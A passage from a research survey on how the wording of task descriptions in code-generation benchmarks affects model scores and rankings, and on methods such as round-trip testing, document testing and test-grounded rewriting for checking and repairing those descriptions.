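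When task descriptions were rewritten to be ambiguous, Pass@1 fell by an average of 7.2 points across six models. GPT-4 accounts for about half of the total loss, and the other five models lost an average of 4.2 points. On the BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-4 lost 27 to 32 points for every type of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than about 10. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4 lost only 4 to 13 points. Because its loss on BigCodeBench was similar for every type of ambiguity, the cause may be something all the rewritten descriptions shared, such as a change in format, rather than the ambiguity.

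Ambiguous descriptions also made models less consistent. On the HumanEval tasks, pairs of programs that GPT-4 wrote from the same description gave different test results 14% of the time with the original text and 28% with ambiguous text.

### When the rest of the task fills the gap

The same change to a description can have a large effect on one benchmark and almost none on another. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) compared HumanEval with 1,055 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The contest problems have long descriptions, limits on input values, rules for input and output formats, and worked examples, and much of this information overlaps.

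Akli and colleagues had GPT-5-mini alter the task descriptions and tested ten models, from CodeLlama-7B to Claude Sonnet 4. Removing one constraint lowered Pass@1 by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Replacing precise words and names with vaguer ones lowered it by 7.1 and 0.2 points. Typing and formatting errors lowered it by less than two points on either benchmark.

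Some of the loss on HumanEval may occur because a model that remembers a solution fails to recall it when the wording changes. The benchmark's problems have been public since 2021. Function names may also trigger recall, or they may help a model understand the task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% on HumanEval with both the original and paraphrased docstrings, but 89% when GPT-5-mini also changed the names.

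The average score on LiveCodeBench changed little, but many individual results changed. When GPT-5-mini removed a constraint, each model went from passing to failing on an average of 39 problems, and from failing to passing on 29. In one improved result, on a problem about the shortest trip through a network of cities, a model used the wrong formula when the description gave the maximum road length and the right one when it didn't. Akli and colleagues think such details can lead a model to use a familiar solution that doesn't fit the problem.

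That may be true of individual problems, but the overall numbers are weak evidence for it. With vaguer wording, 69 problems improved for at least two models, compared with about 59 expected if the improvements had been spread at random. With a constraint removed, 27 problems did, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Most of the improvements could therefore be ordinary variation, since almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer.

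Function-level tasks built from real projects probably fall between these two benchmarks, because the description is short but the solver may also have the rest of the file to work from.

### Rewriting docstrings to improve them

Earlier experiments tried to improve the descriptions. For CoderEval, Yu and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-3.5, with both the developers' docstrings and versions rewritten by engineers, and found that the choice affected the results. The wording of the two versions differed much more in Java, where their BLEU similarity was 18, than in Python, where it was 55. The comparison may understate the value of rewriting, because they had already discarded functions whose original docstrings didn't reflect the code.

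Dainese, Ilin and Marttinen (2024), in *Can docstring reformulation with an LLM improve code generation?*, had a model rewrite HumanEval docstrings, both the originals and versions they had deliberately made worse, before other models used them. The scores of the open models they tested did not change significantly in either case. They concluded that these models were surprisingly insensitive to the details of docstrings, which is hard to reconcile with the large losses that Larbi and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The rewrites may also have failed to raise scores because rewording a docstring can't restore a detail it has lost.

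A model that writes a description from finished code can include details of that code. *ComplexCodeEval* used DeepSeek-Coder-33B to write docstrings from Python functions, then tested nine models with these docstrings and with the developers' originals. All nine models scored higher with the generated docstrings, and the average CodeBLEU score rose from 24.6 to 27.9. However, CodeBLEU measures similarity to the reference code, not whether the programs work.

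### Too little detail and too much

A description with too little detail can lower scores for reasons unrelated to programming skill. One HumanEval task is to compute the product of a number's odd digits. One of Orchid's versions of the description omits the word "odd". Given 3526, a solver that follows this version multiplies all four digits and returns 180, but the correct answer in the test is 15. A more skilled solver would be no more likely to pass unless it remembered the original task.

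A description with too much detail has the opposite effect. *ComplexCodeEval* includes a Java method that tries to turn a comment in a web page into an XML declaration. The developer's docstring gives only that aim and explains that the method returns null if it fails. DeepSeek-Coder's version goes through the algorithm:

1. Check that the data is a valid declaration.
2. Build a piece of XML from it.
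3. Parse the XML with the HTML parser from a library called jsoup.
4. Create a declaration from the name of the first element found.
5. Copy that element's attributes.

A solver given the developer's docstring has to work out a method, whereas one given DeepSeek-Coder's description mainly has to translate the steps into Java. A high score with DeepSeek-Coder's description shows that the solver can follow detailed instructions, but not that it could have designed the solution.

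Few programmers would think of the solution the docstring gives away, which uses an HTML parser. A solver that used another method might handle some inputs differently and fail the tests. Describing the algorithm therefore prevents unfair failures as well as making the task easier. Either effect could raise pass rates when builders add detail, so a rise alone doesn't show that the new descriptions are better or that they give too much away.

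### Whether fair tasks give away too much

Some critics argue that fair benchmarks make models look more useful than they are, because the descriptions answer questions that a working developer would have to notice and resolve. Suppose the task is to write a function that saves an uploaded file under a name the user chooses. An experienced developer would make the function reject a name like `../settings.py`, which could overwrite a file outside the upload folder. If the description mentions this danger, the task tests whether the model can write the check but not whether it would have thought of it.

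If a hidden test includes an unsafe name and the description doesn't mention the danger, a solver could fail for breaking a rule that nobody gave it.

Both sides have a point, because developers can infer only some missing details. Any competent developer should know not to let users overwrite files elsewhere on the system, so a test can reasonably check for this even if the description doesn't mention it. But nobody could guess the name of an error that the project defines itself, so the description has to include the name if a test checks for it. Benchmark builders can make a task fair by stating the arbitrary choices that the tests check and leaving out what a good developer would work out. They will still disagree about borderline cases, such as what a function should return for an empty list.

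A writer model has trouble making this distinction because the safety check and the error's name appear in the same few lines of code. The description will probably reveal both if the prompt asks for every detail, and may omit both if the prompt asks for a short summary. Letting the solver ask questions is another option, but it requires someone who knows the answers.

### Whether rankings change

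If poor descriptions lowered every model's score equally, they would not affect comparisons between models. This is roughly what happened in the HumanEval experiment by Akli and colleagues. After GPT-5-mini removed a constraint, the top four and bottom three models kept their order, and the only changes were among three models that had started within a point of each other.

On LiveCodeBench, the same change swapped the top two models. GPT-5-mini led Claude Sonnet 4 by 52.5% to 51.1% with the original text but trailed it by 48.5% to 49.6% with the altered text. These gaps are about 15 and 12 problems out of 1,055, so either order could be due to chance.

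A few models' results changed much more than others'. GPT-4 fell from fifth of seven to last when Larbi and colleagues made the MBPP descriptions incomplete. In Orchid's smaller set of BigCodeBench tasks, it fell from second of six to fifth when the descriptions contained a word with more than one meaning. Claude 3.5 lost 31 points on the HumanEval tasks when the grammar was ambiguous, but none on the smaller BigCodeBench set with the same type of ambiguity. These uneven results may be partly due to the prompt format or to how the researchers extracted the code from the answers.

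More detailed descriptions can also change how models rank. With the docstrings that DeepSeek-Coder wrote for *ComplexCodeEval*, StarCoder2-15B fell from first to fourth even though its score rose, because three other models improved more. The top four scores were close both times, and the comparison used at most 100 tasks.

Rewording the descriptions therefore usually preserves large differences between models, but it may erase a lead of a point or two. These models are all more than a year old. Current models may be better at guessing what a vague description means, but they still can't infer an arbitrary choice that the description leaves out.

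### When the writer and solver are related

A model might have an advantage in solving a task when it, or a model from the same family, wrote the description, as with GPT-4 in EvoCodeBench. The writer and solver may use words in similar ways or make the same assumptions about what the description doesn't specify.

None of the experiments in this section set out to test this, but in four of them the writer model or a close relative was also a solver:

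| Study | Writer model | How the writer or its family did |
|---|---|---|
| *ComplexCodeEval* | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | DeepSeek-Coder models gained 2.6 CodeBLEU points on average, CodeLlama models 3.0 and StarCoder2 models 4.4 |
| Larbi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Lost 28 points on incomplete MBPP descriptions, while the other models lost 12 to 19 |
| Akli and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Lost 4 points on LiveCodeBench with a constraint removed, the largest loss of any model |
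| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Lost 5.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for Qwen-2.5-Coder and 6.4 for Claude 3.5 |

These results show no sign of a family advantage, but they don't rule one out. Three of the studies used the writer model to make descriptions worse, so any shared assumptions may have mattered less than the missing or conflicting information. Only *ComplexCodeEval* used the writer model to produce helpful docstrings, and the StarCoder2 average depends heavily on one model that gained 7.6 points.

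A direct test would have models from several families describe the same functions, and then have each model attempt the tasks using every set of descriptions. Researchers could then tell whether a high score came from a strong model, clear descriptions, or a good match between the two.

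## Checking a description by running code

People and language models often miss errors when they compare a description with its code. Two methods published in 2024 rely less on a reader's judgment because they turn the description into runnable code. The round-trip test turns it into a new version of the function, and document testing turns it into tests.

### The round-trip test

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, wanted to measure models' coding skill on real projects without paying people to write task descriptions. They borrowed an idea from software testing: if a program compresses a file and then decompresses it, the result should match the original. Their version for code works like this:

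1. Take a piece of code, x, from a project whose tests all pass.
2. Have a model describe it in words, y.
3. Delete the code and put a TODO comment containing the description in its place.
4. Have a model write the missing code from that comment.
5. Run the project's tests on the new code, x̂.

The similarity score, sim(x̂, x), is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail. The method uses several descriptions (N_f of them), generates several programs from each (N_b), and averages the scores:

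RTC(x) ≈ 1/(N_f × N_b) × Σ_y Σ_x̂ sim(x̂, x)

Allamanis and colleagues usually had a model write three descriptions and one program from each. The same model did both jobs.

A model can sometimes guess the missing code from the lines around it, whatever the description says. To correct for this, they repeat step 4 with a comment that contains only "TODO: Implement." and subtract the result. They call the difference the forward lift:

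L(x) = RTC(x) − average score with the uninformative comment

A benchmark builder can adapt this method to check a single description by generating code from it many times. Suppose a solver model writes 20 programs with the description, of which 14 pass, and 20 without it, of which 9 pass. The round-trip score is 14/20 = 0.70 and the baseline is 9/20 = 0.45, so the description adds 0.25.

Twenty attempts each way are too few to be confident that the description helps. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates runs from about −0.05 to 0.55, which includes zero. With 200 attempts each way and the same pass rates, the interval would be about 0.16 to 0.34.

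A negative lift suggests that the description misleads the solver. A lift near zero is harder to interpret, because either the description is uninformative or the code was easy to guess without it.

This calculation needs two scores, one with the description and one without it. Any benchmark that reports Pass@1 already has the first, since Pass@1 is the round-trip score for a fixed description, but few benchmarks report the second. Rahman and colleagues came close to measuring the lift of developers' docstrings in an experiment with real Python classes, and the lift they found was small.

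### Results and later uses

Allamanis and colleagues first tried the method on HumanEval. They removed the docstrings, had seven models describe the benchmark's solutions, and had each model rebuild the code from its own descriptions. The models' round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.96 with their ordinary Pass@1 scores, both on HumanEval and on a set of data science tasks.

The round-trip scores were much lower, however. The best model, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, scored 40%, compared with 76% on the original tasks. Allamanis and colleagues attribute the gap to flaws in the descriptions and to the loss of the worked examples in HumanEval's docstrings. Their 128-character limit on descriptions probably contributed too.

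All seven models are now obsolete, but the correlation is still a reason for caution when using the method to check descriptions, because a round-trip score depends heavily on the model's coding ability.

They then sampled 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source Python projects. The average lift was 7 points for Gemini Nano 2, a small model, and 21.5 points for Gemini Pro.

One example shows how an imprecise description can pass. The code keeps a window of recently seen items and, once the window is full, lowers the count for the oldest one. Gemini Pro described it three times:

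- The first description left out the condition that the window must be full, and the regenerated code failed.
- The second said to "discard the oldest element", which the original code doesn't do at that point. The regenerated code removed the element early but still passed, because adding the next item would have pushed it out anyway.
- The third was simply wrong, and the regenerated code failed.

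The round-trip score was therefore 1/3, and the description that passed was ambiguous.

Benchmark builders have since used the lift from descriptions to filter problems. For *CoreCodeBench*, Fu, Guan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe blocks of code from 12 Python projects and revise the descriptions twice using feedback from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four models then attempted the problems with and without the descriptions. Fu and colleagues kept the problems where the description increased the share of tests passed and those that no model could solve. This left 49% of the problems.

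Experienced engineers then checked a sample of the remaining problems for readability, accuracy and completeness, and accepted 79%, so about a fifth of the problems that passed the filter had a flaw that a person could see. Keeping the problems that no model solved may partly explain this, since models can all fail on a problem because it is hard or because its description is bad.

*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* tests docstrings by having a model regenerate code from them. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote a docstring for each of 238 Python functions in a single attempt, then rewrote the function from that docstring. The new code gave the same test results as the original for 34% of the functions.

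The paper's tool, Documentary, refines docstrings over several rounds at an average cost of about one cent per function. During refinement, the model compares the original and rebuilt code instead of running tests. When the model labeled the two equivalent, tests confirmed this only 66% of the time in the main experiment, although a later part of the paper reports 89%. Running tests is safer when a project has them, and benchmark tasks always do.

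Failed round trips can also be useful. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) describes code and regenerates it from the description to produce altered versions of a program, which developers can use to check whether their tests catch mistakes.

### Document testing

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) first measured how often models' comments are wrong. They had three models write a comment for each of 180 public Java methods from projects in Defects4J, a widely used collection of real bugs. One of the researchers compared all 540 comments with the code, the other methods it calls, and the developer's own comment. A comment counted as inaccurate if it contained any false statement about what the code does or is for.

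At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, as were a third of GPT-3.5's and about a fifth of GPT-4's. This result is much less favorable to GPT-4 than EvoCodeBench's evaluation. The two are compatible, though, because a description can contain an error and still be as good as a hired developer's. Kang and colleagues also chose methods with long developer comments, which may have made their sample harder than average.

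They sorted GPT-3.5's errors into four types:

| Type of error | Example | Can a test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the intent | The comment allows every compression method in a list, but the developer's comment says that only four are supported | Usually not |
| Refers to something that doesn't exist | The comment mentions a method called `addOption`, which the relevant classes don't have | Usually not |
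| Wrong about code elsewhere | The comment says that the returned object records positions in the source code, but it doesn't | Often |
| Wrong about the code shown | The comment says that an invalid input causes an error, but the code returns "not a number" | Often |

The last two types were more common, so Kang and colleagues designed document testing to find them:

1. Give a model the comment and the method's signature, and have it list testable claims in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]".
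2. Have the model write three tests for each claim. It also sees the class name, the code that creates objects of that class, and some example tests.
3. Run the tests on the real code, ignoring any that don't compile.
4. Score the comment as the number of passing tests minus w times the number of failing tests, where w is a weight.

The model doesn't see the method's body, because it might then write tests that match the code instead of the comment.

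The score comes from Bayes' rule, which calculates how much new evidence changes the odds that something is true. Suppose that tests written from accurate comments pass 80% of the time, and tests written from inaccurate ones pass 60% of the time. Each passing test then multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and each failing test multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. With these invented numbers, it takes about 2.4 passes to offset one failure.

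In the experiments, the method worked best when w was above 10, so the passing tests did little more than break ties. This makes sense because one false statement is enough to make a comment inaccurate, even if every test of its other statements passes. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when three of them come from the same claim, because all three may fail if the model misreads it.

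### How well document testing works

Kang and colleagues tried the method on 141 of GPT-3.5's comments that they could label with confidence. For the main results, they left out comments whose errors weren't about the code's behavior. The ROC-AUC was 0.67, which means a randomly chosen accurate comment would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 67% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The ROC-AUC on StarCoder's comments was 0.63.

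This does help separate accurate comments from inaccurate ones, but only weakly. One possible cutoff would remove 46% of the inaccurate comments and keep 72% of the accurate ones. If a third of the comments were inaccurate to begin with, about 27% of those remaining would be inaccurate.

Kang and colleagues tried nine other methods, including BLEU, trained classifiers, and asking GPT-3.5 directly whether the comment matched the code. All did worse, and none had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. Having GPT-3.5 reason step by step before answering didn't help. With only 141 comments, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest relationship.

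A failing test can also show which statement is wrong. According to one comment, a method returns null if it doesn't recognize a column's name. The test for that claim failed because the method raises an error instead. A developer could confirm the mistake by reading the test.

However, some failures are false alarms. One accurate comment described a method as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it. The model added the unsupported claim that a deprecated method does nothing, and the resulting test failed.

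### Tests with newer models

The closest thing to a replication is *CASCADE*, by Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026). Kang and colleagues hadn't published their software, so Kiecker and colleagues built their own version with GPT-4.1-mini. They used comments written by developers rather than by models. They took 71 Java methods whose comments the developers had later corrected, and used each method twice, once with the original comment and once with the corrected one.

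They also added a step that resembles a round trip. The model writes a new version of the method from the comment, and the tests run on both versions. The tool reports a problem only if at least one test fails on the original code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

| Method | Share of flagged comments that were wrong | Share of wrong comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, with four different prompts | 53–59% | 29–67% |
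| Tests written from the comment | 60% | 59% |
| Tests plus regenerated code | 88% | 21% |

Tests alone were only slightly better than the best direct questions. Adding the regenerated code cut false alarms from 27 to 2, but the tool then missed about four out of five wrong comments. In both remaining false alarms, the tests and the regenerated code relied on the same incorrect assumption about something the comment didn't specify.

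Wrong comments are probably much rarer in practice than in this sample, where half are wrong. When Kiecker and colleagues made only 10% of the comments wrong, the share of correct warnings fell to 39% for the full tool and 10–20% for direct questions.

*METAMON* (2025) generates tests that record what the code does, then uses a language model to check whether the tests agree with the documentation. On pairs of tests and documentation from Defects4J, 72% of its warnings were correct, and it found 48% of the inconsistencies.

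Asking a model directly may work better in other settings. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison that used DeepSeek-V3 to check mathematical statements in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A round trip scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines the two shares in the table above, while a model shown both the original text and the formal statement scored 0.85. That round trip translated statements without running a program, so the result may not apply to code.

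Models' direct answers about code can still be unreliable. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models judged whether code met a description and explained their verdicts. On the MBPP problems, 60 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations contradicted its verdict or were unclear, and the number rose to 89 when the prompt also asked for a repair.

None of these later studies updates the error rates for model-written comments. GPT-4's rate of one in five probably overstates how often current models make mistakes.

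### What the checks cannot see

In a round trip, a solver tries to write a program in D, the set of programs that satisfy the description, and running the tests shows whether that program is in T, the set of programs that pass them. Document testing estimates whether the reference code is in D. Neither check uses W, the set of programs the developer would accept, so both measure how closely the description matches the code.

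The free-shipping function, with its mistaken `total > 100`, shows the consequences. Suppose the project's tests include an order of exactly 100, with the expected answer copied from the code:

| Comment | Round trip | Document testing | States the shop's requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Returns True if the order total exceeds 100." | Passes | Passes | No |
| "Returns True if the order total is 100 or more." | Fails | Fails if a generated test uses exactly 100 | Yes |
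| "Checks whether an order gets free shipping." | Passes only if the solver guesses the rule | Has little to test | Only vaguely |

As with `shorten`, a builder who kept only the comments that passed would keep the one that describes the bug.

A failed test can mean that the code is wrong. According to the documentation of the library Bogus, the code should return a random number between a minimum and a maximum, but Kiecker and colleagues' tool found that it crashed when the minimum was very high. The developers then fixed the code. The test showed that the code and the documentation conflicted, but someone still had to decide which was right.

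Round trips also reward descriptions that copy the algorithm. Allamanis and colleagues warn that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the code as its description. They limit descriptions to 128 characters, which makes this harder, but benchmark descriptions are often much longer.

In a milder example from Documentary, a developer had described a four-line function as "Soft breaks", which isn't enough to rebuild it. Documentary's replacement description led to matching code, but it names an internal variable, `br_toggle`, and the value to assign to it. As a task description, it would leave the solver little to work out.

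Both checks can miss omissions. Document testing examines only the claims a comment makes, so it can't detect what the comment leaves out. A round trip can reveal an omission only if the tests cover the missing behavior. Allamanis and colleagues sampled pieces of code that a project's tests run, and found that deleting the sampled piece didn't change the test results about 40% of the time. They discarded those pieces because the tests would have passed regardless of the description.

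A round trip may also fail because the solver made a mistake. Given the same docstrings that Documentary had accepted, GPT-5-nano produced matching code 90% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 75% of the time. Using several strong solvers helps, because if they all fail in the same way, the description is more likely to be the problem. But strong solvers are also better at guessing the code without a description, which reduces the possible lift.

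When the same model writes a description and then writes code from it, the check can miss mistakes if the model makes the same assumption both times. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a similar problem in translating ordinary language into logic, where the formulas before and after a round trip can agree while both misrepresent the original text.

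Finally, neither check can verify a stated reason, such as the one about corrupted files in GPT-4's description of `_cleanup_cache`. If the real reason were to save disk space, the same code would pass the same tests.

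## Repairing descriptions and grounding them in developers' records

Running code can show that a description is faulty, but repairing it requires getting the missing information from outside the function, either from people or from records such as tests, issues and commit messages. Most projects that have tried this use issues or specifications of whole features, so their results apply only partly to function comments.

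### Writing descriptions from tests

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied how coding agents perform when each request builds on the agent's own earlier work. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request covers one or more consecutive commits that changed both tests and source code. Cuadron and Gupta kept a request only if the new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it.

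The writer model receives the changes to the tests, the commit messages, and any linked issues and pull requests. It never sees the developers' source code. The prompt tells it to treat the tests as "the source of truth" and gives it these rules:

- Describe the inputs, outputs, edge cases and errors that the tests check, and nothing else.
- Name the modules, classes and functions that the tests use, with their signatures.
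- State what the code should do, but not how.
- Treat commit messages and issues as "weak hints only", and ignore them where they disagree with the tests.

The resulting specifications have a median length of 493 words, far longer than a typical function comment. The paper's main text names Claude Opus 4.8 as the writer model, but according to an appendix, the specifications were written by Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in rotation, with GLM-5.2 used during outages, and nobody recorded which model wrote which specification.

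Cuadron and Gupta then checked the specifications in three steps:

1. Two models tried to write the code from the specification, starting from the developers' code just before the change and without seeing the tests. Opus 4.8 attempted each candidate eight times, and GPT-5.6 made eight attempts at those Opus never solved.
2. Where both failed, two models looked for behavior that the tests required but the text omitted. Cuadron and Gupta had 294 of the flagged specifications rewritten. They kept unsolved ones with no apparent omission as "hard but fair".
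3. Models from three families compared each specification with its hidden tests. All three had to accept exactly the same text.

In the first step, the two models attempted 14,921 candidates blind and solved 64% between them. Of the 4,404 specifications in the released benchmark, they had solved 78% in that step. A solved candidate was about twice as likely to reach the release as one that neither model solved, so the benchmark overrepresents changes that models can make from a written description.

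After the second step, GPT-5.6 attempted the 294 rewritten specifications and solved 75. Technical failures cut short its attempts at the other 219, so most of these rewrites went on to the third step without a completed blind check.

In the third step, all three models accepted 75% of the 6,688 specifications in the first round. GPT-5.6 rejected 21.5%, about twice as many as either of the others. The models listed 8,539 details missing from the remaining specifications, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 used these to rewrite them. Cuadron and Gupta discarded the 62 specifications that were still contested.

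These later rewrites make up 22.7% of the released specifications. They came after the blind attempts, so the 78% figure is partly based on wording that is no longer in the benchmark.

Both models had failed in all 16 attempts on one in five of the released specifications. When agents reached these requests in the main experiment, they passed them only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than those that had been solved blind. The later rewriting may explain part of this improvement.

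### What tests fix and what they distort

Writing descriptions from tests directly addresses the specification-oracle gap by bringing D, the programs that satisfy the description, closer to T, the programs that pass the tests. In the pylint and Django tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the tests contain the function name `get_annotation` and the return value "0-0-0". A writer model following the BOBA-Bench prompt would probably have mentioned them.

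It doesn't bring T closer to W, the programs the developer would accept. Suppose the shop requests free shipping on orders of "100 euros or more" in an issue, but the developer writes `total > 100` and copies the function's output into a test for exactly 100. Under the prompt, the writer model would follow the test and ignore the issue. The specification would then match the grading but contradict the only record of what the shop wanted.

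This rule makes sense because if the writer followed the issue, every solver that obeyed the specification would fail the test. But it also means that BOBA-Bench gives the lowest priority to the evidence of intent it collects.

OpenAI notes that developers write tests to validate one particular change, so tests also contain arbitrary choices. A model that treats such a test as authoritative when writing a task description can turn an arbitrary choice into a requirement.

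Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains because of a related problem. In each, a model passed a hidden test when it built on the developers' earlier code but failed the same test when it built on its own. The test depended on how the developers had implemented an earlier feature. All three reviewing models had accepted the specifications in these chains, and the problem appeared only when agents ran the chains.

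Because the writer and the reviewers all read the same tests, the reviewers' unanimity is good evidence that the text covers what the tests visibly check, but weaker evidence of anything else. No person has yet checked a sample, although Cuadron and Gupta have prepared a human review of 80 requests. They also state that the benchmark measures correctness against fixed tests, not user intent.

### Adding missing details by hand

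*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent gaps in its task descriptions by having people write them. The writers combined the available issues, commit messages and pull requests into a problem statement, then added two fields. The requirements field lists expected behavior, such as the route names for a web service. The interface field gives the names of classes and functions that the tests call.

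People based the added text in both fields on the developers' solution and the tests, the same finished work that a model would use to write a description. Many gaps remained.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, one of two later projects that repaired the benchmark, began with 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty. Aggarwal and Hu report that it revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. Its builders checked the revisions by having models attempt the tasks.

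*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) audited all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. More than half of the repairs (228) mainly concerned the grading setup or the software environment. In 119 other tasks, the main repair was to add a requirement that the tests enforced but the text omitted. The engineers never changed a test to match the text, because they thought this would change what the benchmark measures.

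One of the repaired tasks asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two solver setups followed the instructions and reported the folder name, `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. The engineers added an instruction to remove the extension. All five systems they tested then solved the task, which no earlier setup had solved.

The engineers required each description to state any new behavior that a hidden test checks and to leave out how the developers' code produces it. This sometimes meant removing information. For example, one description identified the error-handling block to edit, and the repaired version lists only the errors the code should report. The engineers discarded any task with a test that depended on how the developers had written their solution, because explaining the test would have revealed the solution.

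A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' solution, wrote code from each revised description. Dan and colleagues kept the revision only if that code passed the hidden tests. This resembles the second half of a round-trip test, with a person in place of the solver model. A person may be less likely than a model to have memorized the fix, but the method takes a lot of labor. The project used 23 engineers for a total of 404 hours.

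On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and every task was solved by at least one system. This suggests many failures on the old version came from faulty tasks, although the repaired version also excludes 89 discarded tasks.

The engineers took the test as correct and made the description fit it, without asking whether Mac users would rather see `Sample` or `Sample.app`. Blind implementation can confirm that the new text is sufficient to pass the test, but not that the developer needed that behavior.

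### Human checking in RealBench

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *RealBench*, asked models to write 61 whole Python projects from requirements and design diagrams. An experienced programmer extracted the requirements from each project's README file or, if it contained none, wrote them from the code. A second programmer then checked and corrected them.

A README can explain a project's purpose in its developers' own words, so it is better evidence of their intent than the code alone. Requirements written from the code have the same weakness as DevEval's human-written descriptions. A second person reading the code has no more access to the developers' reasons than the first.

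A code-analysis tool produced the design diagrams. Two people corrected each diagram to match the project, and a third helped settle disagreements. Human checking makes a description more faithful to whatever the checkers compare it with, which in this case was the finished project. If the developers had split one job awkwardly between two classes and later regretted it, a correct diagram would still include both classes, and the solver would have to reproduce the split.

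### Helping the solver understand the task

Some researchers leave the benchmark's text alone and help the solver interpret it. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM*, introduced REA-Coder, which works in a loop:

1. A model writes up to 20 questions about the task, with reference answers.
2. It answers the questions from the task description and compares the two sets of answers.
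3. It adds clarifications to the description wherever its answers were wrong.
4. It writes code and runs the public tests, which are separate from the hidden ones.
5. If the code fails, the model hides important phrases in the description and tries to recover them from the code. Any differences become new questions, and the loop starts again, for up to ten rounds.

The researchers tested four models on five sets of programming problems. The gains in the second column below are relative improvements over the best competing method, averaged over the models. The other columns give Pass@1 for GPT-5-mini.

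| Problems | Average relative gain | GPT-5-mini, plain prompt | Best competing method | REA-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 7.9% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| CodeContests-raw | 30.3% | 62% | 66% | 73% |
| CodeContests | 26.8% | 45% | 58% | 61% |
| xCodeEval | 8.6% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | 8.6% | 48% | 60% | 63% |

One weak model, Qwen3-Coder, considerably raises the largest average gains. Its score on CodeContests-raw rose from 23% to 41%, a relative improvement of 76%. Without it, the average gain on that benchmark would be about 15%.

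REA-Coder also helps before it has any test feedback. After the question stage, GPT-5-mini's first program passed on 57% of CodeContests problems, compared with 45% for a plain prompt. Careful rereading evidently helps models catch things in a description that they would otherwise misread or overlook.

The method gets no new information from developers, however. The reference answers come from a model that has read the same description. If the description of the shipping function says "exceeds 100", the model will answer that orders of exactly 100 don't qualify. The model can also add things that aren't requirements. In one example, it added advice to use the Euclidean algorithm, which is part of a solution.

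A model could get the missing information by asking the user. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, built ReqClarifyBench to measure how well models do this. Its 341 tasks consist of 140 games, 101 websites and 100 small applications. The tested model starts with a vague request, asks questions over several rounds and writes a requirements document. Another model plays the user in one of three styles, which the researchers derived from real conversations between developers and coding agents.

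In tests of six models, asking questions consistently improved the requirements documents, especially the details, and the software that models then built. Models that were better at asking questions didn't always write better documents, because they also had to combine the answers correctly. Conversations with simulated expert users were short and efficient, while vague users kept answering but supplied little information. Some new requirements emerged only late, when the simulated users changed their minds.

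The simulated user only stands in for the person who wanted the software. Chen and colleagues had a model reconstruct the requirements for tasks from three existing benchmarks, using materials such as project descriptions, grading rules and reference code. The model had to link each requirement to its evidence, and two of the researchers checked the results. This makes unsupported additions easier to catch, but the evidence still includes finished code.

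Neither approach corrects a benchmark's text. A solver that asks whether an order of exactly 100 qualifies needs an answer from someone who knows. A simulated user that relies on the reference code would say no, repeating the code's bug. The questions could still help benchmark builders, because if several solvers ask the same one about a task, the description probably omits something.

### Who can confirm what the developer needed

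| Project | Source of the added detail | How the builders checked it |
|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta | The developers' tests | Two models attempted the tasks, and three compared the text with the tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues | The developers' solution and tests | People dropped tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the description |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues | Mostly the hidden tests | A second engineer wrote the code from the text |
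| RealBench, Li and colleagues | README files or finished code | A second programmer corrected the requirements |

None of the four papers reports asking the original developers or users what they had wanted. Their checks compare one record of a project with another. Models can do much of this work for thousands of tasks, but agreement between records doesn't show that any of them is right.

Disagreement can be more informative. Suppose an issue from March asks for free shipping "from 100 euros", and a commit in April adds `total > 100` with a test that excludes orders of exactly 100. A model could easily find the conflict. The developer may have made a mistake and copied it into the test, or the shop may have changed its policy after posting the issue. A dated message from the shop could settle the question, but without one, someone would have to ask the shop.

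Like a task description, a record is better evidence if it was written before the code. Later records can also help, for example if a user reports the boundary as a bug and the developers correct it.

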